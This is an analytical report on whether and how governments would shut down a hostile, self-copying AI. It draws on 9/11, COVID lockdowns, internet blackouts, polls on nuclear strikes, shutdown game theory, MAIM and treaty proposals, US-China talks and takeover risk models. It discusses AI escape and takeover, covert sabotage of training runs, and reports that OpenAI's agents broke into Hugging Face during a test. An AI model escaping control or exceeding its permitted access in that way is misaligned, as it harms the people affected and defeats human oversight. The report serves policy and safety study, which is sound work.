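The 9/11 Commission, which investigated the attacks of 2001, reconstructed the American response almost minute by minute. Hijackers flew airliners into the World Trade Center in New York at 8.46 and 9.03 am. What followed was:

- 9.25: The command centre of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stops all take-offs nationwide.
- 9.37: A third airliner hits the Pentagon.
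- About 9.42: The FAA's national operations manager, Ben Sliney, orders every aircraft to land at the nearest airport.
- 10.03: A fourth airliner, United 93, crashes in Pennsylvania after its passengers fight back.
- Between 10.10 and 10.15: Vice President Dick Cheney authorises fighters to engage an aircraft approaching Washington. It is United 93, which has already crashed.
- 10.31: The authorisation reaches the air-defence sector that controls the fighters.

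Nobody had ever ordered all civilian aircraft to land before, but Sliney did so within an hour of the first crash, and about 4,500 aircraft landed safely. The command centre had already banned take-offs while executives at headquarters were still discussing it. These orders were very disruptive, but officials could reverse them, and controllers and pilots knew how to carry them out. Similarly, an AI circuit-breaker would ideally have an operator who already has the authority to use it and a procedure that staff use every day.

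The order to shoot down hijacked aircraft went much worse. Cheney's chief of staff said that Cheney decided in "about the time it takes a batter to decide to swing." So at least one leader readily accepted killing his own citizens, although he probably assumed that the passengers would die anyway. But the air-defence commanders were unsure what the pilots over Washington and New York should do with the order, so they did not pass it on. The pilots' instructions were to identify the aircraft they met. Meanwhile, Cheney believed that the pilots had already shot down "a couple of aircraft."

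A separate group of fighters took off from a base near Washington with permission to fire at the lead pilot's discretion. Neither Cheney nor President Bush knew they were in the air.

The commanders' hesitation may have prevented a disaster. At about 10.30 Cheney authorised an attack on another aircraft, supposedly a few miles away, that turned out to be a medical helicopter. Some of the fighters had also taken off to intercept the first hijacked airliner, which had crashed more than half an hour earlier. In an AI emergency, officials might similarly order an attack on a harmless data centre, or find that the people who had to cut the power wanted to know what the order meant. A forecast based only on what a president would decide would leave out both problems.

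FAA headquarters failed in the opposite way. By 9.34, nearly half an hour before the crash, it knew that hijackers had taken United 93. When the command centre raised the question of asking the military for help at 9.49, someone at headquarters replied, "Oh, God, I don't know." Headquarters never made the request.

### COVID-19 closures

An epidemic is in some ways a better comparison for an AI that spreads by copying itself. Governments facing an epidemic have no human enemy to bargain with or punish, and they have to restrict their own people before most of those people are in visible danger.

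China sealed off Wuhan, a city of about 11 million, on 23 January 2020, when it had reported fewer than 30 deaths from Covid-19. Italy locked down the whole country on 9 March, after more than 400 deaths. New Zealand did so later that month, before its first death. India told more than 1.3 billion people to stay at home with about four hours' notice, which left migrant workers stranded without pay. Sweden never imposed a general lockdown and kept schools open for younger children.

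Some of this variation came from geography and law. New Zealand could close its borders and hope to eliminate the virus, and Sweden's constitution has no peacetime state of emergency. The example of other countries also mattered. Neil Ferguson, an epidemiologist who advised the British government, later said that scientists had assumed a Chinese-style lockdown was impossible in Europe until Italy imposed one. People who say that no democracy would switch off its data centres could be making a similar mistake.

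The closures were still mild compared with a Class 2 shutdown. Power stations, food shops and hospitals kept running, and millions of people could work from home because they had the internet. A response to a hostile AI might begin by cutting off the internet. Leaders also ordered the closures to save lives, and the number of deaths they caused is disputed. No cabinet had to approve a measure that its advisers expected to kill a known number of citizens.

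### When governments waited

Britain locked down on 23 March 2020, two weeks after Italy. Its public inquiry concluded in November 2025 that locking down a week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England in the first wave, nearly half the total. The estimate comes from a model, so the true number could be quite different. The inquiry also thought earlier and milder restrictions might have made a lockdown shorter, or even unnecessary.

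In the previous section's example, a government could reasonably wait for a second alarm unless the delay cut the measure's effectiveness by almost half. The inquiry estimated that a week's delay in March 2020 roughly doubled the deaths. If a threat keeps doubling, a government can quickly run out of time to wait for a second alarm.

Authoritarian states have also been slow. A reactor at Chernobyl exploded early on 26 April 1986, but the Soviet authorities did not begin evacuating the neighbouring town of Pripyat until about 36 hours later, although they could see the reactor burning and had the power to act sooner. Nearly three weeks before the Chinese state sealed off Wuhan, police there reprimanded a doctor who had warned colleagues about the new disease. An authoritarian government may move fast once its leaders are convinced, but its officials have strong reasons to keep bad news from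 them. The engineer who noticed the untraceable cloud accounts might have a better chance of being heard in a country where she could safely tell a newspaper.

Acting early can also go wrong. In 1976 an outbreak of swine flu at an army base in New Jersey killed one soldier, and the American government set out to vaccinate the whole country. More than 40 million people received the vaccine. The epidemic never came, and officials stopped the programme after some recipients developed a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. The government acted on an uncertain and largely invisible threat, but the programme looked cheap and safe when President Ford approved it.

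### Switching off the internet

Governments now cut internet access routinely. Access Now's *KeepItOn Internet Shutdowns 2025* (2026) counts at least 313 shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, the most that the digital-rights group and its partners have recorded. There were 304 in 55 countries the year before, and conflict was the most common trigger for the third year running, according to Media Rights Agenda's *AccessNow, #KeepItOn Coalition Releases Report on Devastating 2025 Internet shutdowns*. These totals don't measure the scale of the shutdowns, because a blocked messaging app and a national blackout can each count as one.

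Iran has gone furthest in cutting off internet access. It imposed a near-total blackout on 8 January 2026, during nationwide protests, and began to relax it about 20 days later. On 28 February it imposed another within minutes of American and Israeli air strikes, according to *Iran's Two-Wave Internet Blackout*, published by the Iranian American advocacy group NIAC. By 5 April the second blackout was the longest nationwide shutdown on record, according to the monitoring group NetBlocks. SBS (2026) reports that access to the global internet had stayed at about 1 per cent of its pre-war level.

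Pishtaz's *Digital siege* (2026), which is strongly critical of the government, reports that Iran's wartime internet blackout was still in force on its 70th day in May, when the country's first vice president called for "fair and equal access." Arab Times' *Iran Internet Blackout Enters 46th Day* (2026) gives an estimate of up to $80 million in losses a day. At that rate, 70 days would cost as much as $5.6 billion.

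Governments sometimes justify internet shutdowns with reasons close to those for containing an AI. Iran also cut access during its war with Israel in June 2025. Internet Society's *Limited Internet in Iran* records nearly 12 days of disruption, including less than three days of near-total shutdown. The government told the public that this would stop the enemy from using Iranian networks, according to New Lines Magazine's *Iran's Internet Blackout Was Decades in the Making*. Access Now's *Breaking records, breaking connections* (2026) links widespread disruptions in Russia to alleged drone threats. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the authorities believed these explanations. Cutting people off during a war also makes it harder for them to organise against the government.

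So some states are willing to disconnect their populations from the global internet for months. But Iran's blackout would not have contained an AI already running in Iran, because the domestic network stayed on. Khaleej Times' *Iran's internet blackout longest nationwide shutdown on record* (2026) reports that people could still reach Iranian websites throughout the war. Copies of an AI on Iranian servers would have lost most of their contact with copies abroad, but they could still have communicated with each other.

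Iran could endure the blackout in large part because it had spent years building a domestic network whose services worked without the outside world. Most democracies have nothing similar, so a president who cut the United States off from the global internet might face stronger pressure to reconnect within days. Iran also let selected users keep their access. Governments will be tempted to exempt themselves in any shutdown, but an AI could escape through any exempt connection.

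The Internet Society's *Internet Shutdowns* finds no evidence that shutdowns achieve their goals. The Internet Society is not neutral, because it campaigns for an open internet, but governments have rarely offered evidence that shutdowns work. Governments keep ordering them anyway, which suggests that a government might try one against an AI without knowing whether it would help.

### What the public says it would accept

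A leader who expects voters to forgive a deadly measure may be more willing to order it. The best-known experiment on this is by Sagan and Valentino, in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, from 2017. They asked Americans to imagine a war with Iran in which a ground offensive would cost 20,000 American soldiers their lives. The president could instead bomb an Iranian city to shock the government into surrender. Different groups read different versions, in which the strike was:

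- a nuclear attack that would kill 100,000 civilians
- a nuclear attack that would kill 2 million civilians
- a conventional attack that would kill 100,000 civilians

Most people preferred the strike to the ground offensive when the strike would kill 100,000 civilians, whichever weapon the president used. Washington Monthly's *Nuclear Testing* reports that almost half still preferred it when it would kill 2 million. About 59 per cent said they would approve if the president went ahead with the nuclear strike, whether it would kill 100,000 civilians or 2 million. At the higher toll, they were accepting the deaths of 100 Iranian civilians for each American soldier saved.

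Some people who would have preferred a different decision were still ready to back the president afterwards, so a leader who relied on polls taken before a crisis might underestimate her support. She would also learn little from the approval figure about how many deaths people would tolerate, because multiplying the deaths by 20 did not change it.

Concern for soldiers' lives explains only part of this. In another version, the United States could end the war through a deal that left Ayatollah Khamenei as a spiritual leader. War on the Rocks' *How Americans Feel About Going to (Nuclear) War* reports that more than 40 per cent of respondents still preferred to kill 100,000 Iranians, and attributes this partly to a desire for vengeance. An AI might make people just as angry, but they would be unlikely to want revenge on the patients who died in a blackout.

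Americans are not unusual in their willingness to use nuclear weapons. *Kettles of Hawks* (Dill, Sagan and Valentino, 2022) reports an experiment in the United States, Britain, France and Israel. Israelis were the most willing to use nuclear weapons and kill civilians, the French and Americans were about equal, and the British were the least willing. In each country, a majority or near majority would support using nuclear weapons when they were more effective than conventional ones, but support fell as civilian deaths rose. This drop is closer to the expected-deaths rule than the identical approval figures of 2017 were, and it makes those figures look like a less reliable guide.

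Other experiments have found similar willingness in China, according to Lawfare, and in India. The MIT Press Reader's *What Public Opinion Says About the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, an interview with a researcher, reports that Americans supported a nuclear attack on Iran equally whether Israel or the United States carried it out, but were less supportive when the attacker was not an ally or partner. Similarly, a public might excuse an ally for blacking out a third country but be furious if a rival did it.

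All these people were deciding about the lives of foreigners, mostly to save compatriots. A blackout at home would kill compatriots, so the results can't show how many of those deaths people would accept. If anything, they suggest that voters would more readily support an electromagnetic pulse over another country than a power cut in their own, even though the pulse would be far more dangerous.

Polls about AI do not fill this gap either. In polling that Wiblin cites, four in five Americans were willing to accept slower development for safety rules, but that is a much smaller sacrifice than accepting deaths. In a useful experiment, researchers would tell people that a shutdown was expected to kill a certain number of their fellow citizens, and would vary both that number and the probability that the threat was real. The probability matters because the imaginary war with Iran was already under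 way, whereas a minister might have to act on a 15 per cent chance that a hostile AI existed at all.

### How much does history tell us about AI?

People remember these cases partly because governments did something extreme. If a cabinet once considered flooding a province and decided against it, the only trace may be a memo in an archive. We therefore can't calculate how often leaders accepted mass deaths when they had the chance. The record of delays is skewed too, because a country will hold an inquiry into a week's delay that killed thousands, but probably not into one that turned out to be harmless. These cases show that a decision is possible, but they are very poor evidence of how likely it is.

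War is also a poor model for a fight against software. The strike in the Iran experiment is meant to frighten a government into surrender, but deaths in a city would give a hostile AI no obvious reason to surrender. The flood of 1938 is a better match. Chiang's government wanted to block the Japanese army, and the harm to villagers was a side effect, as harm to hospital patients would be in a blackout. But officials fighting an AI might be unable to tell where it was or whether it had stopped, as the Nationalists could with the Japanese army.

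Regime type seems to matter less than one might expect. Chiang and the Iranian government could ignore voters and control much of the press, which surely made their decisions easier. But American aviation officials closed the country's airspace, elected leaders ordered much of Europe to stay home, and an elected president approved the 1961 war plan. It may matter more whether the people who would be harmed know about the decision. Hardly anyone downstream of the dikes had been told, and the United States kept its casualty estimates for the war plan secret for decades. Most people could expect to survive the measures that governments explained in public, such as the lockdowns. A government could decide on a blackout in secret, but everyone would notice it within seconds, and the people running the grid would have to cooperate for as long as it lasted.

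Leaders have also been much more willing to plan for foreign deaths than for deaths at home. The Yellow River flood is the only case here in which a state knowingly did something that killed hundreds of thousands of its own people, and its leaders believed they were days from defeat, with the enemy army less than 50 kilometres away. This makes it plausible that a government sure it was about to lose everything would accept mass deaths at home. It is much weaker evidence that a government would do the same in response to a warning of a threat whose probability is disputed, while its power stations are still working normally.

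## Would rival states cooperate against a hostile AI?

Chiang could flood the Yellow River plain, and American officials could order every aircraft in their airspace to land, without another government's agreement. A hostile AI with copies in two countries would be harder for one government to stop alone. If the United States shut down its data centres and China did not, the copies in China could keep working and return to American machines once those were back online. Americans would have suffered a shutdown to gain perhaps a few days. They might end up worse off, because the investigators looking for the remaining copies would have lost their own computers.

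No two rival states have had to decide whether to cooperate against a hostile AI, so the evidence consists of a simple model, arguments about deterrence and treaties, and a short diplomatic record.

### When is it worth joining a shutdown?

Suppose two states must each decide whether to shut down, without knowing what the other will do. Shutting down does a state 2 units of harm. If both shut down, they stop the AI and each gains 10. If only one does, neither gains anything.

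Let q be the chance that the other state joins. Joining is worth 10 × q − 2, so a state should join if q is above 20 per cent. If the state thinks the threat has only a 30 per cent chance of being real, the expected gain from a joint shutdown falls from 10 to 3. Joining is then worth 3 × q − 2, so the state should join only if q is above about 67 per cent.

| Chance that the threat is real | Cost of shutting down | Confidence needed in the other state |
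|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 | 20% |
| 60% | 2 | 33% |
| 30% | 2 | 67% |
| 30% | 1 | 33% |
| 20% or less | 2 | No level is enough |

States need to trust each other less when they have better evidence of the threat or can better withstand a shutdown. A state that sees a 30 per cent chance that the AI is hostile would need much less confidence in its rival if the rival shared logs that doubled that estimate, or if food stores and backup power halved the damage from a shutdown.

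Game theorists call this an assurance game. A state that is sure of the threat wants to join if it expects the other state to join, so it has no reason to cheat. But the outcome in which both states stay online is also stable. Two governments could be certain that an AI was about to take over and still do nothing, because each expected the other to do nothing.

Doubt about the threat can also give a state a reason to cheat. Suppose a state gains 1.5 from extra trade and military advantage if it stays online while its rival shuts down. If it is sure the threat is real, it gains 8 by shutting down too, so it does. If it thinks the chance is 30 per cent, it gains only 1 by shutting down, so it does better by staying online even if it knows that its rival will shut down.

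Agreement is harder when more states are involved. If ten states all have to act, and each has an independent 90 per cent chance of joining, the chance that the other nine all join is 0.9⁹, or about 39 per cent. That is high enough to justify joining for a state that is sure the threat is real, but not for one that thinks it is 30 per cent likely to be real. In practice the decisions would not be independent, and one country's shutdown might persuade others to follow, as Italy's lockdown did in 2020.

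A short first step could help a lot. Suppose each state can see within hours whether the other has shut down and, if it hasn't, can reconnect after losing 0.2 instead of 2. The state at 30 per cent would then gain 1 if the other shuts down and lose only 0.2 if it doesn't, so it should join if q is above about 17 per cent. This works only if each state can check what the other has done, which is hard when some data centres are secret. A hostile AI would also learn of the plan as soon as the first step began.

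Players in RAND's exercise wanted to work quickly with China once they blamed a rogue AI. They were all playing American officials, so they had no way to find out whether China would have agreed.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Some of the best-known work on AI and rival powers is about an earlier stage, when a state is still trying to build a dangerous system. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, claim that rivals would sabotage the attempt. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction that nuclear powers threaten each other with. Their argument has four steps:

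1. If a rival builds superintelligence (AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks), it threatens other states' survival either way. The rival may lose control of it, or may keep control and use it to dominate everyone else.
2. States will therefore act before the rival finishes.
3. Sabotage is fairly easy and defence is hard. Nobody can currently protect a data centre above ground from hypersonic missiles. Building one deep underground could take three to five times as long and cost several hundred billion dollars, and insiders and hackers could still get in.
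4. A government that understands this will expect to lose any project that looks like a bid for dominance, so it will hold back.

Hendrycks and colleagues think this already describes the relationship between the leading AI powers. They set out a ladder of possible attacks:

- espionage against developers' offices, devices and messages
- covert sabotage, such as quietly degrading a training run or making chips fail more often
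- open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them
- physical attacks on the same targets
- wider hostilities, including threats against things that have nothing to do with AI

They expect physical attacks to be unnecessary in most cases, because cyberattacks could do the job with less risk of war.

Losing the AI race to a rival might not threaten a state's survival. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of essays by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that advanced AI is unlikely to let a state disarm a well-prepared nuclear power or block its missiles. If he is right, such a power could lose the race and still deter an invasion. Karl Mueller points out in the same collection that leaders act on what they believe, so a mistaken fear of a disarming strike could still lead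 to an attack. Fearon's argument also doesn't reduce the danger from loss of control, since an AI that escapes may not be deterred by nuclear retaliation.

### Could a rival see the project in time?

A state can't sabotage a project it doesn't know about. Jason Ross Arnold, in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), argues that observing a rival's progress is harder than MAIM requires. Satellite images can show a large data centre but not whether the software inside has just improved. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that spying on most AI companies requires only an undisclosed flaw in Slack or the iPhone. They also suggest inspections, perhaps by AI systems that would report only whether a site was breaking the rules.

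The point about espionage is probably right for most companies, but a spy can learn only what the developer knows. OpenAI did not realise that its agents were attacking Hugging Face until a week after the attack ended, so a foreign agency reading its staff's messages might not have known either. MAIM is therefore much better suited to a deliberate national project than to an accident nobody has noticed.

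Dispersed computing would make spying and sabotage harder. Hendrycks and colleagues note that most AI computing is concentrated in large data centres, which makes a few sites worth attacking. They accept that development may become less centralised and hope that AI inspectors would help if it does. But the threat of sabotage gives states a reason to disperse and conceal their projects sooner. If an AI escaped from one of those projects, the government responsible might take longer to find it.

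It's also unclear what would trigger an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about an "intelligence recursion," in which AI systems conduct AI research with no human involvement, and they think a full-speed recursion would probably lead to a loss of control. But companies can hand research over to AI gradually, so it may not be obvious when the recursion starts. To address this, they propose clarifying the escalation ladder, the list of actions an attacker might take. That would help governments interpret an attack, but it wouldn't tell developers what they must avoid doing. Inspections could distinguish dangerous projects from consumer services if states first agreed on what counts as dangerous.

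The fear of escalation comes from the same uncertainty, since the target may retaliate and may blame the wrong country. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to communicate their intentions clearly, prefer cyberattacks to bombs and build data centres far from cities. They also value covert sabotage because training runs are unpredictable enough to hide it. A developer that thinks its training run failed by chance has no reason to be deterred by the failure, although knowing that rivals can sabotage training runs might still make it cautious.

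History gives limited support to mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). The Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iran's centrifuges, but Iran kept enriching uranium. The United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, as Hendrycks and colleagues mention, but let China test a bomb in 1964. States have sabotaged dangerous projects, but "assured" seems too strong.

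### Sabotage and joint action are different problems

MAIM could prevent a hostile AI from being built, but it is much less useful for predicting what rivals would do after one escaped. Before an escape, a rival state may be able to stop the project alone, and the project's owner can avoid an attack by halting it first. After an escape, a single state might be unable to stop the AI, and the owner might be unable to shut it down. The state where the AI was built could be the best source of help, because its engineers have the model's records and know how it was trained.

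Years of sabotage could make that help harder to get. Suppose American agents have secretly damaged several Chinese training runs, and Washington then warns that an AI is spreading through Chinese data centres and asks Beijing to shut them down. Chinese officials would have good reason to suspect more sabotage. In the two-state example, this would make them less confident both that the threat is real and that the United States would join.

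Hendrycks and colleagues briefly mention "joint off-switches," which would let states disable AI projects together. These would be useful before and after an AI escaped, but would need much more trust between states than the rest of the scheme.

The AI race may also make cooperation less likely. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials could accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if the alternative were falling behind. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. A government that had knowingly accepted a risk thousands of times higher might be slow to admit to a rival that it had lost control.

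### Air strikes to enforce a ban

In March 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed in *Time* magazine that governments ban large AI training runs everywhere, with no exceptions for militaries. He expected superintelligence built under current conditions to kill everyone. He wrote that if a country outside the agreement built a large cluster of AI chips, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike." He also argued that nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to enforce the ban. He later clarified that he meant conventional strikes, not the first use of nuclear weapons.

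The expected-deaths rule explains why someone with Yudkowsky's beliefs would accept this. Suppose a strike has a 5 per cent chance of starting a nuclear war that kills 1 billion people, which makes the expected death toll 50 million. The strike is justified under the rule if it lowers the chance that AI kills all 8 billion people by more than about 0.6 percentage points. Yudkowsky thinks the risk from AI is close to certain, so a strike that reduced it only slightly could pass. Someone who puts the whole risk at 0.5 per cent would reject the strike even if it were sure to eliminate that risk.

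In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), the investor Marc Andreessen objected that proposals of this kind could require large amounts of violence and death to prevent a danger that nobody had stated as a testable hypothesis. It is fair to demand a testable hypothesis from anyone who wants to bomb another country. But a risk can exist even if nobody can test for it safely, and his objection would apply equally to a well-founded warning about an AI that had not yet escaped.

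A ban on dangerous AI would be hard to enforce by military threat, because the countries most able to build such an AI have nuclear weapons. When Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. A threat to bomb a Chinese or American data centre would be much less credible. Even a successful strike would only delay a country that could rebuild, and it would do very little to stop an AI that had already copied itself elsewhere.

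Yudkowsky accepts attacks on data centres as a last resort, as do Hendrycks and colleagues. The main difference is that Yudkowsky wants the attacks to enforce a rule that also binds the attacker, while under MAIM, Hendrycks and colleagues' proposal, each state judges its rivals for itself. Yudkowsky's version gives the target less reason to see a strike as a grab for power, but states would have to agree to the rule first.

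### Draft treaties

MIRI has since published drafts of such an agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by researchers including Scher and Barnett, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The agreement would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations, a tenth of the level at which the EU normally presumes systemic risk. Members would put all AI chip clusters except small ones under monitoring and stop research that leads towards superintelligence. As a last resort, they could use sabotage or force against a project that broke the rules.

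The drafters concede that the political will for this does not exist, and that new training methods could make the limits less effective. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that militaries want the very capabilities a voluntary moratorium would give up, and that without verification each side would assume the other was cheating. This is a strong argument against a promise to stop, but a weaker one against MIRI's draft, which assumes distrust and includes both verification and the threat of force.

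In the essay collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain that verification would be difficult because military and civilian AI are often the same technology. Inspectors would therefore have to see a country's military and commercial secrets. Vaynman and Volpe instead propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military systems distinguishable from civilian ones, for example by using different hardware. That might reduce the danger of war, but a civilian system can also escape, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face during a company's test.

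Even a treaty that failed to prevent an escape would help afterwards. Its members would have a list of large data centres, inspectors who knew the buildings, and some practice in checking each other's claims. These would make a joint shutdown faster and make each side more confident that the other had joined. An agreement on only the list and the inspections seems more achievable than one that also bans something.

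President Trump has said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. That makes a treaty like MIRI's very unlikely while he is in office. He has been much more willing to make limited arrangements with China.

### What have the United States and China agreed?

American and Chinese officials discussed AI risks in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026 the two governments held the first AI dialogue under their trade-consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). After Xi's state visit to Washington later that month, both governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents.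 *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official texts, which are nearly identical apart from the name.

| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Super Intelligence Dialogue | AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | Exchanging views on risks and benefits | Exchanging views on risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

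CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said both leaders had agreed to the term "super intelligence," but the Chinese text doesn't use it. Beijing also gives the dialogue a smaller place in its diplomacy. When a reporter asked whether the dialogue was enough to govern AI worldwide, a foreign ministry spokesperson said the United Nations should be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

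In November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the channel would let either side promptly warn the other of a serious incident. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, also quotes him as expecting the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

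In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence ministry declined a call from the American defence secretary. A hotline message about a rogue AI would need to reach someone with the authority to close a data centre, and include evidence that the person could check. A hotline also depends on governments hearing about incidents in time. Australia learned of the Medicare breach 12 weeks after it happened, and a hotline could not have passed on the warning before OpenAI gave it.

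Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. The Chinese account of the meeting does not mention the dialogue or the channel. At a press conference the next day, Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails," but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he did not say what they would be or when they would apply. He also said, "Whoever wins SI wins," according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026).

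Bessent later told CNBC that the presidents had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included this commitment. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government had explained how it would monitor compliance. Such a rule might prevent some accidents, but it would not cover how either side should respond to an AI that no military controlled.

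*中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report from 聯合新聞網, says the United States and China set their next dialogue for 27 November. No public account of that session had surfaced by early December, so it's unclear whether it took place. According to the same report, Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led the September dialogue, and preparations for the next one were part of the trade talks. Trade officials may be well placed to make a deal, but other people would have to trace an attack or disconnect a network. An argument over tariffs or chips could also delay the AI talks.

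Military contacts may be just as useful in an emergency. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that defence officials held two days of talks on crisis communications in Washington in early November. A memorandum on preventing accidents was still unfinished, and the presidents were due to meet within days, for the fourth time that year. These officials would probably be the first to need a working line if one side had to explain a sudden shutdown or, in the extreme case, a nuclear pulse that could look like a first strike.

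So far the two governments have agreed to talk and to warn each other. In the two-state example, a trusted warning could raise a state's estimate that the threat is real. But neither government has promised to shut anything down if the other does, and such a promise would do more to raise q.

### Countries that host the computers

A bilateral channel leaves out every other country where an AI might be running. For example, a data centre in Malaysia might belong to an American company and rent processors to a developer in a third country. Neither Malaysia nor the developer's government could stop the AI alone. Malaysian officials could cut the data centre's power, but they would not have the model's records or know which other sites held copies. The developer's government could get the records but could not send anyone to switch off the data centre.

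The host would have to decide largely on another government's word. Its businesses would bear much of the cost, and it might suspect that Washington or Beijing wanted to damage a competitor. The June order against Anthropic, which cut off foreign customers without warning, gave it some reason to think so. But a host that refused could suffer an air strike over a model it had never controlled, since both MAIM and Yudkowsky's proposal allow attacks on data centres.

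American policy could reduce the number of hosts. Trump said in November that he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad. If he enforced this, a single American order would cover more of the computers that mattered. Other countries would then depend more on the United States to give that order. Companies elsewhere could still build their own data centres.

On 16 November the US Commerce Department also restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, over Chinese objections, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). TechRadar says the restrictions target Chinese organisations that rent computing power in overseas data centres. To comply, the owners of those data centres will probably have to check their customers' identities more carefully. The same checks could help them notice an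 AI renting processors under a false name, although rules aimed at China might miss an account that claimed to be Canadian.

Host countries could settle some of this before an emergency. A host might agree to disconnect a named building for 24 hours if the developer's government asked. That government would have to send its evidence within the 24 hours and pay for the disruption if it was wrong.

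## How do risk analyses use assumptions about state behaviour?

Anyone who estimates the chance of an AI takeover has to assume something about governments, because an attempt succeeds only if nobody stops it. Most published analyses pay far more attention to the AI than to the people who would try to stop it. Their assumptions about states can change the conclusion substantially, even when they appear only in a footnote or are built into a single probability. The evidence here is the analyses themselves, arithmetic with invented numbers, and a few studies of forecasters, so it can show which assumptions matter but not which are true.

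### A fault tree without governments

Engineers use fault trees to trace an accident back to the combinations of events that could cause it. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew one for superintelligence. Six conditions must all hold for a catastrophe:

- AI that repeatedly improves itself can become superintelligent.
- Somebody builds an AI that can start this process.
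- Containment fails.
- People fail to give the AI safe goals.
- The AI does not make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters the AI from acting unsafely.

Containment here means anything that keeps the AI from gaining enough of an advantage to dominate the world, which would include a government cutting the power. But the model leaves out measures taken by the rest of society; according to a footnote, "We do not model these other types of containment as risk reduction interventions." It includes people trying to keep up with an AI by enhancing their own brains, but not people deciding to shut off its power. Governments appear mainly at an earlier stage, as possible sponsors of boards that review risky research.

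Adding governments to the analysis would be simple in principle. Because all the conditions must hold, an independent barrier that works a tenth of the time would cut the total risk by a tenth. However, Barrett and Baum describe two different ways that barriers combine. They first write that containment fails if either the limits on self-improvement or the containment of the finished superintelligence fails, and then that it fails only if both do. If each fails half the time, independently, the chance of failure is 75 per cent under the first account and 25 per cent under the second. Only the second makes sense for a series of barriers, since under the first every extra safeguard would make failure more likely.

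The analysis also makes the working assumption that losing control to a superintelligence is not in itself a catastrophe. If permanent loss of control counts as one, the last three conditions no longer matter and containment becomes the final barrier. Leaving out governments is then a much more serious omission.

Barrett and Baum assigned no probabilities in 2016. The following year, with Roman Yampolskiy, they used the model to study a disagreement between the researchers Nick Bostrom and Ben Goertzel. The three disputed points were all about the AI's values, not about what governments would do.

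### Governments in Carlsmith's argument

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2022) assigned probabilities to a similar chain of conditions in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report he first published in 2021. Each probability assumes that the earlier conditions are true, and all of them refer to the period up to 2070.

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes feasible to build highly capable AI that makes plans and understands the uses of power | 65% |
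| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| It is much harder to build systems that won't seek power than attractive ones that will | 40% |
| Some systems seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the probabilities of the premises gives about 5 per cent. Governments affect the fourth and fifth premises. Carlsmith expects a good number of smaller incidents before the trillion-dollar one, so the fourth premise requires that people fail to respond adequately to them. The fifth depends on "correction," his term for people noticing that an AI is seeking power and stopping it.

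The next table keeps his estimates about the technology and changes only those two premises. The figures for those premises are invented, except in the first row.

| Assumption about governments | Fourth premise | Fifth premise | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's estimates | 65% | 40% | 5.1% |
| Good response to early incidents and to the final emergency | 30% | 10% | 0.6% |
| Good response only in the final emergency | 65% | 10% | 1.3% |
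| Poor response in the final emergency | 65% | 90% | 11.6% |
| Poor response throughout | 95% | 90% | 16.9% |

Two people could agree completely about AI and still give risk estimates that differ by a factor of almost 30 because they disagree about institutions. Carlsmith's low and high estimates for all the premises gave an overall risk of roughly 1 to 40 per cent.

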